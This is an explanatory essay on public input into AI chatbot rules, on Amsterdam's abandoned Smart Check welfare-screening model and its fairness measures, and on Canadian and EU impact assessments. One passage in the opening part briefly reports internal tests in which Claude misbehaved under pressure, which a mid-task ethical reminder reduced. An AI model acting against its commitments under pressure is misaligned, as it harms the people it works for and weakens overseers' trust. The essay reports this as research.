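ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the text of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Experts can spot a legal problem or an inconsistent argument that a survey participant would probably miss. However, readers cannot tell from a list of their fields what the experts objected to or which passages Anthropic changed as a result.

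An 84-page argument would be difficult to assemble from short statements on Polis, but members of the public could still judge the cases it is meant to settle. In one of ITPro's examples, a user asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude should answer, assuming that the user wants to stay safe, but be more hesitant if someone asks how to make the gas. A representative group could say where it would draw the line between these requests, and Anthropic could compare the answers with its text.

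Anthropic says that Claude's constitution reflects its current thinking and will evolve (Fortune, 2026). In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi first asks how and when it will change. This matters for participation because a group that wants a change needs to know whom to persuade and by when.

Anthropic later began meeting scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company says it wants to learn how good character forms and holds up under pressure, and that it does not intend to align Claude with any one tradition. It hopes the discussions will inform Claude's constitution, its training and the behaviour Anthropic tests. The company plans to consult legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

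At these meetings, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience when someone is under pressure to act against their values. This led to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

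Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The researchers could test this by comparing results on the same task when the tool returns the ethical reminder, when it returns a neutral sentence, and when there is no tool. If the neutral sentence worked as well, the content of the reminder would matter little. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for the size of the effect, and results from internal tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The company has promised to publish more.

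The tool is a good example of outsiders contributing an idea that engineers might not have had. The outsiders had no say in which commitments the reminder contains, since those come from Anthropic. The dialogues also reach scholars and clergy more readily than ordinary members of their communities, so they cannot replace a representative sample.

### The Stanford forum on AI agents

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. The 503 participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal collaborated on the forum.

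The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, academics and nonprofit organisations checked the briefings for accuracy and balance. This check is a useful protection when companies have an interest in the answer, but it does not cover the choice of questions.

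Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses if safeguards protected privacy and user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of assuming them.

A developer could turn the first of these almost directly into a design requirement that the agent must not complete a payment until the user has seen and approved the amount and recipient. A tester could check this in an afternoon. The companies' published comments are much less specific. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. The lab's announcement does not mention any company changing a product because of the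 forum.

The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies. The forum would be easier to judge if each company said beforehand which product decisions were open and reported afterwards what it had done about them. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment with AI agents as people's representatives, described in the previous section, likewise tested a method and was not a public decision about a product.

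### How much power the public had

The exercises differ more in the power they gave participants than in their size:

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who decided | What demonstrably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Participants, within limits set by the organisers | Participants' votes, under the organisers' rules | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
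| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | The Spec's wording on political content |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | No passage that readers can trace to a particular expert |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | Anthropic, with ideas emerging in discussion | Anthropic | An experimental tool |
| Stanford forum, 2025 | The organisers | Each company, for its own products | No reported product change |

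The public had the most power over a small research model, but the company kept the decision when the exercise concerned a product that people used. On Arnstein's ladder, OpenAI's survey and the Stanford forum were consultation. They still had some value. OpenAI changed a rule and gave reasons for rejecting other changes, which is more than there is to show for most of the projects in the previous sections.

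### Should companies write these documents alone?

The main argument for public input is that many choices about how chatbots behave are not technical. OpenAI itself argues that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make when values conflict. Engineers know more than nurses or shopkeepers about how to train a model, but they have no special authority on whether it should lecture a manager who does not want to hire women.

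Companies also have their own interests. One of the three goals in the Model Spec's introduction is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", and a company could be tempted to avoid controversy even when users would benefit from a frank answer. OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimise answers for revenue or for time spent on the site without benefit to the user. Outsiders can hold it to that commitment, but the company can also rewrite the Model Spec.

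A third argument for public input is that developers can miss what matters to the public. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a wide gap between the beliefs and priorities of AI specialists and those of everyone else, and proposes that evaluations of AI draw on the public's experience of using it. The best evidence is still the 2023 accessibility principle, which ordinary Americans thought important but Anthropic's own list had not covered.

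The case for leaving the final decision with the company is strongest where harm depends on scale. A participant who ranks four answers sees one user with one request, and may not consider that the same permission might let a campaign produce a different message for every voter. OpenAI can see that risk, so it was reasonable for it to refuse tailored political persuasion even though many participants wanted it.

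Public votes can also be unfair to minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes Anthropic's 2023 experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it involved a kind of majority rule. The group consensus score only partly reduced this problem. It is also unclear which majority should count, since a constitution written by Americans would govern conversations with people in India and Kenya who had no vote.

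Someone must also make the document consistent, train the model to follow it and answer for the results. Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible much more easily than they can hold a thousand survey participants responsible. Anthropic found the training harder than expected. Early versions of its models responded to "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous answers. A group that only writes principles could not correct such a fault.

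These are good reasons to let a company refuse a proposal, but weaker reasons to let it choose all the questions as well. An independent organisation could set the agenda and recruit the participants, and the company could agree beforehand to answer every recommendation in writing. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. That proposal concerns the speed of AI development, but the same independence would be useful for behaviour documents.

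Companies could also give up some decisions entirely, starting with defaults. A company might keep control of hard rules on weapons and mass manipulation, where a mistake could harm many people, and let a representative group decide some defaults, such as whether a chatbot should offer unsolicited moral opinions. Users who disliked a default could still ask for something different, so a poor choice would do limited damage.

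When a company keeps the final decision, it should give participants its reasons before they vote. The Stanford participants changed their views on risky tasks when they considered possible safeguards, which suggests that people can weigh such trade-offs if someone explains them. OpenAI could show its argument about mass targeting to a new group and ask it to rank the same political answers. If most people still wanted tailored messages, the company could refuse, but it could no longer say that they had not considered the risk.

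## Testing for unfair treatment: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a system that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city largely followed the approach that advocates of ethics by design recommend. It chose a model that people could inspect, consulted welfare recipients, tested for bias, corrected some of the bias it found and ran a pilot. It abandoned the system after the pilot.

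The city also gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and aggregate test results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what they found. Such openness is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have published comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems that governments use.

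### The aim and the model

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and pass the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of a joint investigation by three news organisations.

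Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. Officials were also mindful of a national scandal in which the Dutch government, with the help of an earlier algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

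The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised a particular score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then decided whether the case merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision on the benefit. The city trained staff not to trust the score too readily.

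### Four ways to measure unfair treatment

Leaving nationality out of the model did not tell the city whether the model treated nationalities alike, because other features can be related to it. To find out, the city had to compare the model's flags with the correct answer for each case, group by group. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
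|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Of those it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

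The model counts as fair on a measure when the figure is the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The figures also reveal each group's base rate, here the share of applications that really merited investigation. Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants were 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those who needed no investigation. Those who needed none were therefore 13.70/25.86, or 53%, of the group, which leaves a base rate of about 47%. The same calculation gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants. In every 1,000 people, the results were roughly these:

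| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Correctly left alone | 393 | 226 |

These base rates come from the city's test data and are weak evidence about Amsterdam's welfare applicants in general. Under the old process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation, so the 13-point difference may partly reflect how officials judged people in the past.

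### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the first followed from the second because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

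The argument takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate and let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of applications meriting investigation that the model flags. Correct flags then make up *p* × TPR of the group. There are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for every correct one, and dividing the wrong flags by the 1 − *p* who need no investigation gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

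This is about 26% for Dutch applicants (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44) and about 44% for non-Dutch applicants (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59).

Suppose the model had a false discovery rate of 36% and a true positive rate of 50% for both groups. The first term would still differ, so the false positive rates would be 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for the others. For any nonzero values the groups share, the false positive rate for the others would be 1.67 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The two rates would be equal only if the base rates were equal or the model made no wrong flags (or, trivially, if it never flagged a case correctly).

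Chouldechova's theorem is therefore that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot have equal false discovery rates, equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates all at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. It concerns three conditions:

- Among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who turn out to be positive cases matches the score.
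- Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The proof does not depend on the source of the scores, so it applies to a caseworker's estimates as well as a computer's.

Press accounts of Smart Check make a stronger claim, to which the city's own figures give a counterexample. Pulitzer Center's story says that a system built to meet one standard of fairness will inevitably violate others, and Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. If the Dutch results stayed the same and the model flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, so that their false positive rate fell to 25.86% and their false discovery rate rose to 39.60%, both measures would be equal across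 the groups. The gap in the share flagged would fall from 18 points to 8, and the gap in false positive share would shrink slightly. However, the model would find only 27% of the non-Dutch applications that merited investigation, down from 59%, a measure that is not on the list of four.

A city might reject that bargain, but it is a choice about which errors to accept, and the theorem leaves it open.

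The theorem also concerns exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept small differences, and show on five real datasets that many models can come close to equality on all three measures even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, so whether a model can meet all three measures depends on how large a difference people will tolerate. In Amsterdam, if the Dutch results stayed the same, a false discovery rate of 34.6%, a true positive rate of 39.4% and a false positive rate of 30.9% for non-Dutch applicants would be consistent with the formula. Each is about five points from the Dutch figure, whereas the original false positive rates were 18 points apart. The city could therefore have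 asked for a model with these rates, although the formula does not show how to train one.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) challenges the assumption that base rates are fixed. It finds that equal error rates and equally reliable flags can coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Such a change may be realistic for people who commit fraud deliberately, but it is less so for those who misunderstand a form.

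### The measure Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that the main harm was an investigation without cause, and that no group should bear more of it than another. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and overlooked the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

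The false positive share also has a practical advantage. To calculate it, a city needs to check only the people the model flags and count everyone else. The false positive rate also requires the correct answer for people the model did not flag. In Amsterdam, that answer was a caseworker's agreement that they needed no investigation, which is weak ground truth.

However, two groups can have the same false positive share even if people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group. With base rates of 47% and 60%, a Dutch applicant with a correct application would have a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 37% chance. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group has correct applications, so the same share of wrong flags gives each of those applicants a higher chance of being flagged. The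 difference nearly disappears when few applications contain errors. With base rates of 3% and 5%, the chances would be 15.5% and 15.8%. The choice between these two measures therefore mattered a great deal in the city's test data but probably much less among ordinary applicants.

The original model failed by the city's measure. In May 2022 the city tested it on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

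The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model's errors, these affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city used reweighting, a method that Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, developed. The past cases stay as they are, but some count for more than others when the model learns from them. Each case gets this weight:

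weight = share expected if group and outcome were unrelated / share observed

In an invented example, a city has 1,000 past cases, 400 of them from people with a non-Western nationality. Half of all cases merited investigation, but 60% of those in the non-Western group did. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, 200 non-Western cases would have merited investigation. The records contain 240, so each of those cases gets a weight of 200/240, or about 0.83.

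| Group and outcome | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, merited investigation | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, did not | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with error. It still scores each application without data on the applicant's nationality.

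In testing, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the team could continue "because it was fair".

That was true of the characteristic the city had corrected and the measure it had chosen. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap as well. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to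 migrant women in certain postcodes.

Whether reweighting makes a model fairer depends on why the base rates differ. If officials investigated migrants too readily or judged them too harshly, the recorded difference is partly an error, and reweighting helps to correct it. If the records are accurate, reweighting trains the model on a false pattern.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues simulated the second case with medical prediction in mind in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). Across 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was also a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from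 this increase. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

A missed diagnosis harms the patient, but a welfare applicant whom the model fails to flag avoids an investigation. In Amsterdam, overcorrection would harm Western applicants, because the model would flag more of them.

### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

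The training data fairly clearly explain the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, because the city had taken them from people staff already suspected. Problems are much rarer among ordinary applications. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a real problem in data where half the cases had one. If only 7% of live applications have a problem and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

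The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and several causes could have worked together:

- The training data contained only people whom the city had investigated, so the model learned nothing from applications that caseworkers had waved through. A pattern that holds among suspected cases may not hold among all applicants.
- Reweighting may have overcorrected. The city set the weights using past investigations, and the right correction for those need not suit new applicants.
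- The reversed bias matched the caseworkers' own bias, against women and Dutch nationals. Something about how these groups apply, or how investigators judge their cases, may produce the pattern whoever does the first screening.
- The pilot was small, and part of the difference may have been chance.

A rough calculation can check the last possibility. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, which includes zero. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would narrowly reach statistical significance.

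A pilot with an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference would need about 6,400 applicants, four times as many as Amsterdam's pilot had. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to between 5,000 and 8,000 applicants, about enough to compare men with women but too few to test for unfair treatment of migrant women in one postcode. The extra testing would also have exposed thousands more people to a model the city already suspected of discriminating.

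The city could have collected much of this evidence at less risk. Investigators had already rechecked old applications without consequences for anyone. The city could have repeated that exercise with the reweighted model on a random sample of recent applications, including some that the model did not flag, and adjusted the threshold before any applicant was affected. It would still have needed a live pilot to learn how staff respond to the scores.

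### The advice to stop

The people the model would screen had objected to it long before the pilot. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to end the project. It argued that it was discriminatory to treat personal characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the system disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

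The council had said that the model should not exist. The city responded by changing the model's design, removing age and some other variables, and continued with the project, which is placation on Arnstein's ladder. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, and told the journalists there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Other bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved the project.

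Elected politicians had little more influence at this stage. City council members heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, his main reasons were that the system would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

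No screening process can be certain to be free of bias, including the one the city went back to. Only weeks earlier, the city's executive had agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. It did so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the city's audit office dated 10 October. It also promised to discuss with the city council, in the first half of 2024, how far the city could exclude bias from its algorithms and the trade-offs involved. That discussion would have been more useful before the pilot, when the council could have set a limit on the differences it would accept.

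### Where the accounts differ

The city and Lighthouse Reports agree on the main events but describe the results differently:

| | The city's account | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| False positives | Fewer than under the old method | More people flagged, and too many of them wrongly |
| Bias | Analysis inconclusive | Bias against women and Dutch nationals |
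| End of the project | November 2023 | November 2023, or autumn 2024 |

The later end date, from Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, is probably a mistake. *Slimme Check* (2024), a listing by the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), dates the city's account of the finished project to 19 July 2024.

The pilot may have had two phases. The Pulitzer Center reports that it began with a limited set of applications that a caseworker also reviewed, while Lighthouse Reports describes a model that screened every incoming application from June and fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If both accounts are right, the city could compare the model directly with its caseworkers only in the first phase. The Algorithm Register lists a different period, April to July.

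The disagreement over false positives matters more, and part of it may come from counting different things. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applicants and are wrong about 40 of them, while the model flags 120 and is wrong about 66. The model's flags are slightly more reliable (55% are wrong, compared with 57%), but 26 more people are investigated needlessly. The city's stated goal was a lower proportion of false positives. A small improvement in that proportion would fit the journalists' finding that the model flagged more people, but it would not justify the city's statement that the number of false positives fell.

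The journalists report the differences in outcomes that appeared in the pilot, and the city says it could not tell whether the model had a discriminatory effect. With 1,600 applications, both accounts can be true. Groot Wassink's later statement to the city council does not settle whether the model was biased. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot if it had shown "enormous bias".

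The journalists' figures also have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers and considers the results substantively the same.

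### Did the method fail?

One reading is that ethics by design failed under nearly ideal conditions. The city spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and ended with a model no better than the staff it was meant to replace. De Zwart thinks the city took "something that is fundamentally a bad idea" and applied every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend. He suggested that the city build a system to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

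The other reading is that the method worked, because it led the city to end the project before the model became routine. The city found a serious bias before the model affected anyone, tried a correction, and discovered in a limited pilot that the correction had not held. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after outside scrutiny.

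The second reading is right about the testing, because without group-by-group measurements and a pilot, Amsterdam would probably have put a biased model into permanent use and believed it fair. But the tests alone did not stop the project. The city had set no numerical limit in advance, and an alderman made the decision, knowing he would have to defend it politically. Another official could have taken the same inconclusive analysis as permission to continue.

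The first reading is more convincing about the system's purpose. Dainow and Brey's method starts with checking whether a system's aim is compatible with basic values, and the Participation Council's objection that the system was disproportionate belonged at that stage. The city responded with better variables and more careful handling of data, but a model used to find a few problem applications among many correct ones will still flag many innocent people unless it is very accurate. The council did not need a pilot to raise this objection, and the city would have lost little by settling it before the pilot.

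Stopping also left the old process in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city's own analysis had found that process to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

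## Deciding whether to release

Amsterdam decided what to do with Smart Check without a limit agreed in advance. Some governments try to settle more of this before a system goes into use by having officials complete an impact assessment, a documented forecast of whom the system may harm or benefit. In Canada, the result determines which safeguards the system needs and who has to approve it. The assessment protects people only if officials forecast honestly and someone has the power to reject the system.

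### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for completing it. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, advises the department to use a team with mixed expertise and to involve its privacy office. The department must also consult its lawyers. The team fills in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system as built. The department then publishes the final version.

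The team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The last column below gives invented scores for a federal model that selects benefit applications for investigation.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, and who the clients are | 22 | 13 |
| System | What it can do and who built it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, and whether it keeps learning | 15 | 8 |
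| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, security, accuracy and bias | 55 | 27 |
| Total | | 169 | 90 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about the risks, such as keeping audit trails and letting people challenge decisions. If the department gets at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level.

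The example scores 90 out of 169 (53%), which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points (80.5%), the department could reduce its score to 76.5 (45%), which is Level II. With 61 points (79.2%), it would get no reduction.

In the directive's 2023 text, the levels have these consequences, among others:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision on each case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
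| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system can make it | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system can make it | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it | The deputy head, who runs the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A single mitigation point can therefore determine whether a person must make the final decision on each application and whether the head of the department must approve the system. Any scoring system with cut-offs has cases like this. A department close to a cut-off could sensibly follow the rules for the higher level, since another team might have answered one question differently.

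The expert review has some force because the department must publish it, or a plain-language summary, before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, Levels II to IV all require a review, though a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The reviewers can be contractors or work for another part of government, so they are not always independent.

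### Weak points in the scoring

A system with the maximum score on the questionnaire can still be released if the Treasury Board approves it, and no score means the department should abandon the idea. In Dainow and Brey's method, by contrast, a project should stop if its purpose conflicts with basic values.

Another weakness is an instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the team doesn't know an answer. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on the risk questions it makes a system look less risky when the team knows less about it. If the team in the example could not answer questions worth six points, its score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would drop to Level II. The second assessment before launch may correct this, but only if the team has found the answers by then. It would be safer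 to give an unknown risk the highest score until someone has investigated it.

Consultation also has little effect on the score. It is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could get none of them and still reach 67 points, or 87%, which is enough for the full reduction. The published form does show whom the department consulted and whether they raised concerns, and critics can use that information.

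The government has tightened the rules since 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, and added more detailed questions to the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had proposed that departments approve a summary of how each system is fair, effective and transparent, and submit it to the secretariat before launch. Someone outside the department would then at least see the case for release.

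### Two employment insurance systems

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* report a low score for a system that helps manage a workload of employment insurance recalculations. These recalculations can change what a claimant receives, and the modified process gives priority to active claims. The system scored 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation, which resulted in Level I.

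These numbers fit an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, which had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale, the risk score is 24%, just inside Level I, and the mitigation score is 63%, too low for a reduction.

Because the system scored at Level I, the department did not need expert review or have to notify claimants that it was using the system. As one safeguard, officers would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about the file. But claimants who have never heard of the system have little reason to ask, so the safeguard would protect more people if the department told them about the system.

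A similar system prioritizes recalculations that are more likely to change a claimant's benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put this system at Level II, although its risk score was only 27. The two systems cannot have been scored on the same scale, because 27 points are more than 25% of the maximum only if the maximum is below 108, and 30 points are within 25% only if it is at least 120. The departments most likely used different versions of the tool. Anyone comparing published assessments should therefore compare percentages and check which version each assessment used.

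### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete it before they first use a high-risk system, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. The same requirement applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

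A city with a welfare screening model would therefore have to do an assessment. An ordinary private employer that buys software to rank job applicants would not, even though the Act classes that software as high-risk.

The assessment has six parts:

1. how the organisation will use the system in its work
2. for how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
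4. what specific harm it might do to them
5. how people will oversee it
6. what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. Article 27 has no points or levels, and does not require the organisation to wait for the regulator's approval. A city could describe a serious risk of wrongful investigations, list some countermeasures, notify the regulator and launch the next day. The regulator could then choose to use its other powers under the Act.

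In similar cases, an organisation can rely on an assessment that it or the system's provider has already done. This saves work when ten cities buy the same product, but it is risky if their residents differ, because the provider may not know that one city has many applicants who struggle to read the form and the appeal letter. The AI Office has to supply a template for the assessment. When the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, it said it was preparing guidelines that would include one.

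### Does the AI Act require consultation?

Under Article 27 of the Act, the organisation has to name the groups that the system is likely to affect, but it doesn't have to speak to them or involve them in any other way.

The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most organisations to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. The final Act moved the idea to recital 96 of its explanatory introduction, which says that organisations "could" involve such representatives where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty.

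Article 95 requires the AI Office and national governments to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover subjects including stakeholder participation in design. A company that signs no code has no duty under this article to consult anyone.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring consultation. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act complements the data protection assessment, so a city could consult claimants once for both. However, a city that does not want to consult them can argue that consultation was not appropriate.

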